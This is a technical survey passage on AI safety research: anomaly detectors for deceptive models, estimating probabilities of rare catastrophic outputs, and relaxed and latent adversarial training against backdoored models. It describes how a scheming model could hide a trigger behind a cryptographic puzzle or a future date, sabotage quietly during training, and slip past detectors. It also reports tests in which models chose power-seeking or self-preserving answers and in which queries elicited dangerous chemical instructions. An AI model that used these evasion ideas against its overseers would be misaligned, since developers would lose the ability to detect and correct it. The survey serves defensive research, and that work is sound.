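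They then tried many combinations of features and scoring rules on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors had only the trusted examples, while others, which they call offline, also had the unlabeled test examples, as if the developers had been collecting suspicious cases over time. The offline detectors did modestly better. The table gives their average AUROC over the datasets, with all scores computed from the models' activations. "Same answer" covers the questions on which Bob's faulty rule gives the same answer as Alice.

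| Model | Offline scoring rule | All questions | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Mistral 7B | Likelihood ratio | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | Expectation maximisation | 0.778 | 0.801 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quantum entropy | 0.791 | 0.806 | 0.766 |

The quantum entropy rule looks for directions in which the test examples vary more than the trusted ones, and gives extra weight to distance along them. The "same answer" column is the closest to the vault, because the model gives the answer Alice would give but gets it from the wrong rule, and the detectors did about as well there as elsewhere. But no detector worked on every model and task. For Llama, the average scores on non-arithmetic datasets were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Johnston and colleagues also left out the combinations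 of model and dataset in which the model never learned to behave differently for Bob. They conclude that such detectors might help where single mistakes do little harm, but that both detectors and evaluations probably need to improve before anyone uses the detectors where the stakes are high.

### Whether these detectors test reasons

None of these detectors contains an explanation of the model's answer. Most of them measure whether the activations are unusual, which can happen for reasons unrelated to the output. This is closer to the ordinary anomaly detection that ARC wanted to move away from. Johnston and colleagues found that the detectors' success closely followed how well a linear boundary could separate the activations for Alice from those for Bob. That suggests the detectors work when the two cases look different inside the model, whether or not that difference produces the answer.

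In a quirky model, this may not matter much. The name determines which rule the model follows, so a detector that picks up the kind of name has found part of the reason for the model's behaviour. The name is also a very prominent signal, because training made it the only thing that mattered. The signal might be much weaker in a model that changed its behaviour after some subtle inference about its situation.

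Johnston and colleagues also used attribution features, which estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if they altered the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between words. These features come closer to reasons because they describe which parts of the network produce the answer, whereas raw activations only record what the network computed. But datasets that were easy for one kind of detector were typically easy for the others, so there is little sign that the attribution features picked up something the others missed.

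Some of the tests that the Alignment Research Center suggested in 2022 would be harder, because the visible behaviour is the same in both cases and nothing as obvious as a name distinguishes them. For example, a model might write a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly, either because the model itself lacks the answer or because it is portraying a character who doesn't know it. A detector that has been given many examples of the first case would have to flag the second as new. Success on a long list of such pairs would be much better evidence that the detector responds to the reasons for the behaviour.

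### Harmless novelty

A detector that works perfectly may still be unusable, because good behaviour can also have new causes. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted set. If the AI later stops a real robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason the explanation doesn't cover, so the detector flags it just as it would flag tampering. Christiano raised this problem in the original proposal. Matolcsi gave a more extreme example, in which a robber and the AI fight over the diamond with swarms of nanobots. He doubted that any natural definition of "the usual reason" would include the nanobot defence but exclude tampered cameras. He also expected false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different kind of drill, while his colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish. He noted that this disagreement is hard to settle without an algorithm to discuss.

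ARC replied that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be superhuman at using them. It also argued that for deceptive alignment, it may be acceptable to flag every novel situation and have people look more closely. That isn't an option in ELK, where the goal is to handle cases people can't judge. ARC's main answer was to define the normal reason more carefully using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond.

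In both the quiet case and the clever defence, the safe diamond accounts for both readings, whereas a robber who tampers has to produce each one separately. ARC therefore looks for the earliest point that the two readings' causal histories share. On a new input, the detector may use new mechanisms to explain each reading, but it must use as few mechanisms as it can to explain why the readings agree. In the clever defence, they still agree because the diamond is safe, as in training, so the case passes. With tampering, the mechanisms that explain each reading separately need not explain why the two agree, so the case is flagged. ARC thought this looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but mostly set it aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

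A later version relies on tampering being fragile. If we remove half of an honest AI's actions, the diamond may get stolen, but the footage will still be consistent across cameras. If the AI is tampering, removing half of its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. So if a predictor forecasts inconsistent footage for some subset of the planned actions, the plan probably involves tampering.

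Matolcsi thought this test was clever and perhaps useful, but saw little connection between it and heuristic explanations. A plan with many actions has exponentially many subsets, although he expected some efficient search to get around this. The AI could also hire people to tamper with all the cameras, and removing the hiring would then leave a consistent picture. ARC could try deleting parts of the explanation instead of actions, but he couldn't see what would happen after deleting a fact such as "gravity is constant". The test also fails when the robber does the tampering. An honest AI that defends every camera would appear to be tampering, because removing half of its defence would leave the robber in control of half the cameras. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

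### When the usual reason is already deceptive

Whether this method can detect deceptive alignment depends on how broadly the explanation describes the model's normal behaviour. Matolcsi pointed out that a scheming model always acts to gain power in the long run, so it behaves well in training and attacks later for the same reason. A mathematician who reviewed ARC's agenda in 2026 considered this problem fatal, because the detector would have no unusual reason to flag.

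That conclusion seems too strong. At a finer level of detail, the paperclip model's honest predictions depended on its belief that it had to be accurate to survive, and that belief no longer plays the same role when the model attacks. ARC's argument that the outputs vary for different reasons relies on this level of detail, but nobody has shown that the right level exists. If the explanation is too detailed, the detector will flag harmless cases that are merely new, and if it is too broad, the detector will miss the attack. Matolcsi was unsure that any level avoids both problems, and never understood why ARC believed one had to exist.

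He adds that a scheming model might already have committed small, invisible acts of sabotage during training. The rule with $\varepsilon$ tolerates some contamination of the trusted set, but only if the owners know roughly how much there is. A larger $\varepsilon$ also makes the detector flag more of the rare but legitimate reasons.

Christiano has since described a way to catch such a model without relying on the idea of a usual reason. In a 2026 discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that an estimator would never report that a model is "trying" to take over. But developers could use it to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and that probability should jump when an attack begins. This would work whether or not the model had been scheming all along, but it would miss a takeover that left nothing for an investigation to find.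 To handle that case, Christiano said, ARC would have to return to the philosophical work of referring to the causes of what people observe.

### Where the idea stands in 2026

In June 2026, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed five ingredients of its plan and marked only MAD as optional. He wrote that the hope behind MAD sounds sensible in English, but nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. He had no idea how it would work and had the impression that nobody else at ARC did either, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. He thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in unintended ways. ARC has mostly put MAD on hold while it studies why models perform well.

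Christiano has more recently described the same order of priorities. He still believes explanations will help developers train models on the causes of good results as well as on the results themselves, but says ARC hasn't spent much time on this lately because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. The last step in ARC's plan is to refer to something like the diamond itself as the cause of what the cameras show. Christiano has some thoughts about why that should work, but calls them far from a complete story.

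## Estimating the probability of rare model outputs

Mechanistic anomaly detection stalled partly because nobody could define when two outputs occur for the same reason. Low probability estimation (LPE) avoids this difficulty because it aims only to estimate the probability that a model produces a certain kind of output on inputs from a stated source. It also drops the requirement that the model never fail. Researchers might estimate how often a model fails without finding any bad input, as with the 100-bit model.

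### Why a tiny probability matters

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) describes a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. Until 2032 it behaves as its developers want, and then it does something completely different. The developers could test it on newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model would probably notice details that don't fit, such as the wrong president, and behave well. To trigger the bad behaviour, they would need a convincing article from 2032, which is hard to write years in advance.

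Hilton suggests leaving such details blank and filling them in at random. The developers still wouldn't know which combination looks convincing, but with enough randomness, one of them might. Almost none of the resulting articles would fool the model, so the probability of bad behaviour might be one in a trillion. In 2032, ordinary newspapers will be convincing and that probability will be close to 1. Even the tiny probability matters, because it is evidence of behaviour that could later become common.

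The Alignment Research Center needs the estimate only to separate deceptive models from harmless ones, and it expects their probabilities of catastrophic action to differ widely. Such actions are too complicated for a harmless model to take by accident, but a deceptive model will occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested.

Rare failures also matter when a model isn't deceptive, because a model that answers a billion queries a day will produce a one-in-a-billion failure about once a day.

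### The model, the detector and the distribution

LPE has three ingredients. The model $M$ turns an input $x$ into an output $M(x)$. The catastrophe detector $C$ labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The distribution $D$ specifies how likely each input is. The task is to estimate

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

when $p$ is too small to measure by random sampling.

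ARC's example is an engineering assistant that receives a project description and suggests an action. A detector flags actions that would cause large-scale harm. ARC counts a behaviour as catastrophic only if it must never happen, so destroying all life on Earth qualifies but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not. Even if the detector were fast enough to check every output during deployment, blocking one in an emergency might itself be dangerous.

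### Three conditions, each one in a million

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how knowledge of a model's structure could help. Suppose someone examines the detector and finds that it outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold. Suppose they also learn, from the structure of the model and the distribution, that the conditions are independent. If each holds with probability $10^{-6}$, then

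$$p = 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Random sampling would need about $10^{18}$ inputs to see one catastrophe. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about a million inputs each, or 3 million in total. Each condition would then occur only about once on average, so the estimates would be rough. With 10 million inputs per condition, or 30 million in total, each would occur about ten times, enough to estimate its rate to within about a third.

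The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be a trillion times too low. If they could never all hold at once, the true probability would be zero. The 3 million samples can't establish independence, because even two independent conditions would coincide only about once in $10^{12}$ inputs. Evidence for independence has to come from an analysis of how the model works.

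Hilton imagines something similar for the 2032 model. An estimator might find three neurons, one that checks the president's name and two that check other details, and work out that the bad behaviour follows if all three fire. It could do this without an input that makes them fire together. Real networks will have far more complicated structure, so ARC wants an algorithm to do this work.

### An experiment with small language models

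Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output whichever of the 48,262 tokens in their vocabulary they score highest. The study treated the output of a chosen token as the "catastrophe".

The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and English words. Each token was drawn independently of the others, so the inputs were mostly gibberish. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution and counted how often it output each token. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, or all of them where there were fewer. Each estimation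 method could run the model about $2^{16}$ (65,536) times. With that many runs, random sampling has less than a 1% chance of producing a token whose probability is $10^{-7}$.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, where the target is more common, and corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$, each success counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. Suppose the model outputs the target exactly when two particular words both appear, each independently with probability 1/1,000, so the true probability is $10^{-6}$. If we raise the probability of each word to 1/2, a quarter of the samples succeed, and each success counts as $(1/500)^2 = 4 \times 10^{-6}$. The average is still $10^{-6}$, and a few dozen samples are enough to get close to it.

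Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's score, then samples the helpful tokens more often. Because it chooses each position independently, it can miss interactions, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) handles these by taking a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs that give the target a high score.

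The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score on each sample, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and estimates how often the gap would close. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works on the activations just before the model computes its scores. It splits each sample's activations into a part $a$ along one direction that matters for the target, and a remainder $b$. It assumes $a$ and $b$ are independent, so any $a$ can be paired with any $b$. With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and QLD's estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. Sorting makes it unnecessary to check every combination.

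If the target output occurs only when both parts are unusual, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) can detect a probability of $p$ with roughly $1/\sqrt{p}$ samples instead of $1/p$. Recombining the parts doesn't help if only one of them matters.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.40, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.70. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The column for the best constant guess serves as a proxy for random sampling.

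| Layers | Best constant guess | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD at every size, and GLD barely improved on a constant. QLD's loss was 32% below the constant's on the smallest model but only 18% below it on the largest. MHIS kept its advantage as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton attribute to interactions between tokens. But its average loss of 1.48 on the largest model is slightly worse than the loss from always guessing ten times too high. MHIS's loss also varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, it was 0.55 on one and 2.30 on another, close to the constant's 2.49 there.

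More advanced sampling methods might have widened the lead. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* says that such methods exist, but the researchers didn't implement them because they were more interested in activation extrapolation.

### How the scoring affects the ranking

Several methods often estimated a probability of exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton solved this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates using the true probabilities of the other tokens, which real users would not have.

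Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same models and distributions with a loss that stays finite at zero. They also introduced a method that breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If a tenth of the remaining samples pass each threshold, nine steps reach a probability of one in a billion. At each step, the method discards the samples below the threshold, copies the rest, and varies the copies slightly so that they don't stay identical. The samples are activations instead of text, and the method draws them from a distribution fitted to the model's ordinary activations.

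When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat QLD and both importance-sampling methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates far more, QLD beat the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so its lead in the earlier results may be partly due to the correction.

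Parulekar and Liu also point out that the "true" probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its estimated probability has a standard error of about 48%. They haven't tested models with more than four layers, and they warn that some of the activations their method generates may correspond to no possible text. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a safety certificate.

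### Estimating without finding an example

Importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But someone who knows what the function does can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that output as $2^{-256}$. A deceptive model could use a function like this to hide its trigger, which is why ARC stayed interested in activation extrapolation even though that method did worse in the comparison.

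QLD is far from that goal. It uses only the last layer, and even with many more samples its results levelled off at a point still worse than importance sampling. The researchers concluded that $a$ and $b$ are not really independent.

ARC's more ambitious proposal treats the detector as extra layers at the end of the model and estimates the distribution of activations at each layer in turn. In the simplest version, the estimator approximates each distribution with a multivariate normal distribution, which has a mean for each activation and a covariance for each pair. It uses the approximation at one layer to find the best-fitting normal distribution for the next, and repeats this until it reaches the detector's output.

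ARC considers this approach fundamentally flawed. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers match. The answers always match, but the estimator has no record of how the first layer computed its answer, so it treats them as two independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. To avoid this mistake, it would have to consider all the layers together.

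The other flaw concerns impossible activations, which no real input can produce. Consider a function that is equally likely to be always 0 or to have a single bad input among $N$, when nobody can efficiently tell which. A reasonable estimate of the failure rate is $1/(2N)$. But if the estimator excludes impossible activations, it can give a nonzero answer only when a bad input exists, so it would usually have to answer zero. If it includes them, it will go wrong on any model that checks its own calculations for consistency. ARC tentatively proposes tracking summary facts, such as averages and covariances, without requiring that they describe any actual distribution.

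### Extrapolating from a model's responses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does not use the model's internals. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal a thousand times and then a harmful answer. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A test that samples one answer per query would find almost no harmful answers, but the elicitation probabilities show how close each query came to producing one.

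Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. The researchers found that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose one query in 100 exceeds $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, so the formula predicts that one in 10,000 will exceed $10^{-2}$ and one in 100,000 will exceed $10^{-1}$. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful answer, yet could predict that a much larger set would contain a query that works one time in ten.

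They tested this on Claude models from 2024, using 100,000 queries that a language model wrote to obtain instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50 because some predictions were far off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. In another experiment, they forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05 in the highest probability.

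This method works on much larger models than Wu and Hilton's, but the two address different questions. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries, and they tested extrapolations over at most three orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that adversaries may adapt. The 2032 model is a worse case for the method, because if the model behaves perfectly on every test query, the ten highest probabilities contain no sign that its behavior will change.

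### Whole responses in 2026

A filter can easily block a single unwanted token, and researchers worry more about long responses and sequences of actions. Most of the 2026 work deals with these. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model would give a harmful response to a fixed query. They sample from unsafe versions of the model, made by altering its activations, and use importance sampling to estimate the rate for the original. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) instead use a random walk over complete responses. Their experiments measured the readability of stories from a small model.

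Another approach is to spend more computation on partial responses that look likely to end badly. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the ideal guide for choosing these responses is the probability that the event will eventually happen given the words so far. This is hard to obtain because, before the first word, it is the same probability the researchers are trying to estimate. Training a guide on ordinary responses is also hard, because the event hardly ever appears in them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal representations as the guide, without further training, and report better estimates than random sampling on safety-related tasks.

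These methods make LPE more realistic, but they rely on sampling, so they help most with failures that researchers can provoke. They would fail on a trigger hidden behind a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256.

### Could an estimate be too small to notice?

ARC's proposed standard for an estimator is to do about as well as random sampling with the same computing time. For a rare event of probability $p$, the typical error of $N$ random samples is about $\sqrt{p/N}$. If a catastrophe has probability $10^{-18}$, the typical error with a million samples is about $10^{-12}$, a million times larger than the probability being estimated. An estimator could therefore meet the standard and still be unable to distinguish the deceptive model from a harmless one.

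ARC replies that an estimator should have to find structure to meet this standard on every network, and that one capable of this would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. This is a hope, since nobody has built such an estimator yet. ARC also replies that rough estimates can be useful even when exact ones are infeasible. One of its examples is a logical formula with five true-or-false variables and three clauses, each of which fails for one-eighth of the possible assignments. If the clauses were independent, the chance that a random assignment satisfies the formula would be $(7/8)^3 \approx 67\%$. The true figure is 20 out of 32, or 62.5%.

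This works less well if someone chose the formula to have a particular property. A trained network isn't random either, because training selected its parameters, so ARC proposes having the estimator follow the training process. Overestimating the probability is also a problem. For example, a model might write fake instructions for a weapon in a story but never real ones. An estimator that missed the link between the story and the fake instructions would predict a danger that doesn't exist.

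### No formal distribution of real inputs

Estimating the probability of an output requires a distribution over inputs, and nobody can write down the distribution of inputs a deployed model will encounter. When an audience member raised this with Hilton, he replied that adversarial training has the same problem, since testers must also come up with plausible situations. Low probability estimation (LPE) makes the problem easier, because testers need only a distribution that includes the dangerous input.

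ARC suggests two ways to construct an input distribution. Developers can add noise to the training data, or treat a red team (a group that searches for inputs that cause failures) as a source of random inputs and estimate how likely it is to succeed. Hilton adds that someone might define a distribution without being able to sample from it, such as all inputs that SHA-256 turns into a long string of zeros. An estimator that worked from the definition could perhaps handle such a distribution.

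A broader distribution is more likely to include the dangerous input, but the estimator then has to detect a smaller probability. The uniform distribution over all inputs contains every possible trigger, but most of its catastrophic inputs may never occur in deployment.

ARC concedes that none of this catches a deceptive model that waits for an input the developers don't know about or can't produce. ARC hopes to handle such cases by understanding the inputs as well as the AI does, which it says is closely related to eliciting latent knowledge. The hardest cases therefore still require solving the problem that LPE was meant to simplify.

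### Assuming a reliable detector

ARC says it doesn't know how to build a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe but that a useful model would almost never trigger. Its default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI as the detector. This AI could flag anything it doesn't understand, spend more time on each action than the stronger AI did, question the stronger AI, and run experiments to check the stronger AI's claims.

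The detector can miss almost every catastrophe and still be useful. If it notices one in a million, the estimated probability will be a million times too low, but the estimate might still be higher for a deceptive model than for a harmless one. In the vault example, even a very skilled tamperer might get caught one time in a trillion. ARC hopes developers can estimate the probability of detected tampering and train the AI to reduce it, so that it learns to protect its sensors without training on any examples of sophisticated tampering.

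However, if the detector can never recognise some catastrophic actions, a model that knows which ones can take them and appear harmless. False alarms are also a problem. Image classifiers often misclassify carefully altered pictures, and a harmless model might similarly produce actions that the detector wrongly flags as catastrophic. If this happened more often than a deceptive model's mistakes, the estimate could no longer distinguish harmless models from deceptive ones.

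ARC has given the catastrophe detector less attention because it thinks it is more likely to fail at estimation than at finding a useful definition of catastrophe. It planned to build a more robust detector by using mechanistic anomaly detection to tell whether an action looks harmless because it is harmless or because the model chose it to look that way. That work is mostly on hold, so the approach still assumes a detector.

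### Which methods depend on today's models

The definition of LPE needs only a program, a detector and a distribution, and doesn't mention neural networks. Hilton says ARC's approach must eventually deal with any formal system, including a model that runs Python code and reads the results. He agreed with an audience member that this sounds "scarily ambitious". The methods researchers have tried depend on much more than the three things in the definition.

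| Method | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|
| ITGIS and MHIS | Inputs made of tokens with known probabilities, and gradients with respect to those tokens |
| GLD | A numerical score for each possible output |
| QLD | A final linear layer that turns activations into scores |
| Splitting on activations | Last-layer activations that follow the fitted distribution |
| Forecasting from elicitation probabilities | Output probabilities, or many responses to each query |

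Importance sampling would still be valid if the architecture changed. Its estimates are correct on average for any model, provided that researchers can compute the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, and gradients only help it find good inputs. But being correct on average is a weak guarantee, because if the method rarely finds a success, it returns zero almost every time and an enormous overestimate otherwise.

QLD depends more on current model designs. Because the last step is linear, the values of $a$ that produce the target with a given $b$ form a single unbroken range, which makes the sorting trick possible. With a different last step, researchers might have to check all 4.3 billion combinations separately. A system that calls other programs would lose gradients first, since nobody can differentiate through an ordinary web search or a line of Python that deletes a file.

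## Adversarial training on relaxed inputs

An estimate of how often a model fails can reveal a problem but doesn't fix it. The usual fix is adversarial training, which Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) propose for high-stakes uses, where good average performance is not enough. But adversarial training requires examples of the failure, which developers may be unable to find.

### Inputs that nobody can write

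Christiano illustrates the limits of searching by supposing that the $N$th way for a model to fail takes $2^N$ seconds to find. A year of searching would find 23 failures, and a thousand years would find only 33. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce failures that the search did not find.

More searching doesn't help if a deceptive model waits to misbehave until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published the primes, but anyone who had them could check them with a single multiplication. To trigger the misbehavior during training, the adversary would have to factor the number.

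*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) generalises this to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. One example is proof that a certain year has arrived, such as the 2032 that Hilton's model waits for. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an even harder case, because the adversary can't show that an input containing one exists.

### Describing the situation instead

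Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a bad input without constructing it. He calls the description a pseudo-input, and one example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model if it would behave unacceptably. Honest mistakes and failures to do anything interesting don't count as unacceptable.

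Christiano wanted the adversary to easily find a description on which the model behaves unacceptably, whenever one exists. He also wanted a good model to be able to behave acceptably on every allowed description. These aims conflict because each description allowed to help the adversary is another one the model must handle. Any model would fail on "inputs that would cause this model to want to kill everyone", so he excluded descriptions of that kind.

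Hubinger's version weighs each description by its probability, so it needs no such ban. For a model $M$ and a description $\alpha$, the penalty is

$$L_M = P\big(\alpha(x) \mid x \sim \text{deploy}\big) \cdot P\big(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x),\, x \sim \text{deploy}\big).$$

The overseer estimates how likely an input in deployment is to fit the description, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on an input that does. The penalty is the product of these two probabilities. Suppose the overseer expects one input in 10 million to contain the factors, and thinks the model would then behave unacceptably with probability 0.9. The penalty is $9 \times 10^{-8}$. For "an input about cooking", with probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a trillion, the penalty is $10^{-14}$, so the adversary would choose the description that mentions the factors.

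The product is the probability that an input fits the description and the model misbehaves on it, so it can't exceed the model's total probability of misbehaving in deployment. The adversary could reach that total with the description "an input on which this model behaves unacceptably". The second factor would then be 1, and the first would be the total probability itself, which is the target of low probability estimation. Hubinger allows this but notes that the work still has to be done somewhere. A more specific description is useful because it gives the overseer a hint about where to look.

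### An overseer made from the model

Hubinger's overseer is an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult many copies of it. The overseer finds the descriptions and estimates both probabilities. But if the model is already misaligned, an overseer built from it may be misaligned too.

One remedy he suggests is to let an older, trusted copy check newer ones. Suppose a copy can reliably oversee its successors for just under 1,000 training steps. The developers check the model before that limit. If they find unacceptable behaviour, they can repeatedly halve the interval to locate the step where it began, in about ten checks, and retrain from just before it. The guarantee covers only models that training could reach, so the procedure may fail on a sufficiently bad model as long as it prevents training from producing one.

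The overseer can't sample inputs that contain the factors, so it has to work out the model's behaviour from its internals. Hubinger wants the overseer to be uncertain by default, so it penalises an opaque model even if nobody can show that the model is bad. Developers must therefore be able to find a model that performs well and is transparent enough to convince the overseer. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition and sees little chance for the approach without it.

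A commenter objected that training a model against the overseer's judgement could teach it merely to look acceptable. Hubinger replied that the judgement only has to work until the model becomes deceptive, so the danger is ordinary overfitting, which he thought solvable. But that makes the method a way to prevent deception, and it offers little once a model is deceptive.

### Changing activations instead of inputs

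Jermyn (2022) proposed a more practical form of the idea in *Latent Adversarial Training*. The adversary changes the model's activations while it processes an ordinary input. If certain activations in the middle of the network trigger bad behaviour, the adversary can set them directly instead of finding an input that produces them. Researchers had already used similar training on image classifiers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reported that networks trained to resist altered images were still highly vulnerable to changes in their middle layers.

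Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the method as a contest between two optimisations. Let $f_{\theta_1}$ be the layers up to a chosen point and $g_{\theta_2}$ the remaining layers. For training inputs $x_i$ with correct outputs $y_i$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

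The inner step looks for the change $\delta_i$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The outer step adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss under that change. Ordinary adversarial training differs only in adding $\delta_i$ to the input $x_i$.

Suppose one activation is 0 on ordinary inputs and 10 when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, and the model misbehaves whenever this activation exceeds 5. With $\epsilon = 6$, the adversary can raise the activation to 6 and expose the misbehaviour. With $\epsilon = 3$, it can't do so through this activation. Even with $\epsilon = 6$, training might not remove the misbehaviour, because the model could satisfy the objective by raising the threshold from 5 to 7, and the factors would still trigger it.

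Making $\epsilon$ much larger doesn't solve the problem, because an adversary with enough freedom can make any model fail, for example by pushing the last layer towards a forbidden word. Jermyn suggested putting the last few layers off limits, letting the adversary change no more than about 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* replied that the size limit might bring back the original problem, because the adversary would then need to find many small changes in earlier layers that together flip the switch, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter proposed limiting the total amount of change instead, so that the adversary could make a few large changes or many small ones.

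Another objection is that this training may teach the model to make its switches harder to find. Jermyn agreed that it encourages this, but hoped that the model would become robust instead. He also thought the method couldn't make a model safe after it had developed robust deception, so developers would have to use it from the start. He suspected that early deception would be a simple circuit that detects training and is connected to a switch. If a model could instead become deceptive suddenly, with its switch already well hidden, the method might fail even if developers used it from the start.

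### Tests on planted triggers and unfamiliar attacks

Casper and colleagues tested whether latent adversarial training removes failures that developers don't know about. They planted trojans, which are hidden responses to particular triggers, in a model and then trained it further on clean data. They compared the method with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes to activations. None of these methods had access to the triggers.

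For each method, they plotted performance on ordinary data against performance under attack and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. The table shows how much more latent adversarial training improved that area than ordinary adversarial training did.

| Task | Test | Additional improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 18 types of attack not used in training | 68% |
| Classifying images | Trojans triggered by an added patch | 68% |
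| Classifying images | Trojans triggered by a natural feature | 1.5% |
| Detecting descriptions of injury | Attacks written by people | 1.1% |
| Detecting descriptions of injury | Trojans | 1.0% |

Both large improvements are for images. Part of the advantage against new attacks arises because ordinary adversarial training left most of the image classifiers more vulnerable than before. Casper and colleagues also tried attacking several layers and kept those that did well on clean and attacked data, which may make the method look better than it is. Of the image tests, the natural-feature trojans are closest to a model whose bad behavior is triggered by something in the world, and there the improvement almost disappears.

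The text-based injury task came from Ziegler and colleagues, whose adversarially trained classifiers remained somewhat vulnerable even to the kind of attack used in training. In this task, "ordinary" adversarial training meant changing the numerical representations of words, because gradients can't directly produce altered text.

The most worrying result is that, in some configurations, both kinds of adversarial training made language models more susceptible to their trojans. A developer who didn't know about the trojan couldn't notice this, because the evidence appears only on inputs with the trigger. Some methods provably remove backdoors, but only for restricted kinds of functions.

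Later work aims the changes at particular harmful behaviours instead of any increase in loss. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how a model represents its decision to refuse a request and reports an improvement. The improvement is useful against users who try to talk a model out of refusing, but it is weak evidence about triggers, because developers can write down the requests that a model should refuse.

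### A small region with a proof

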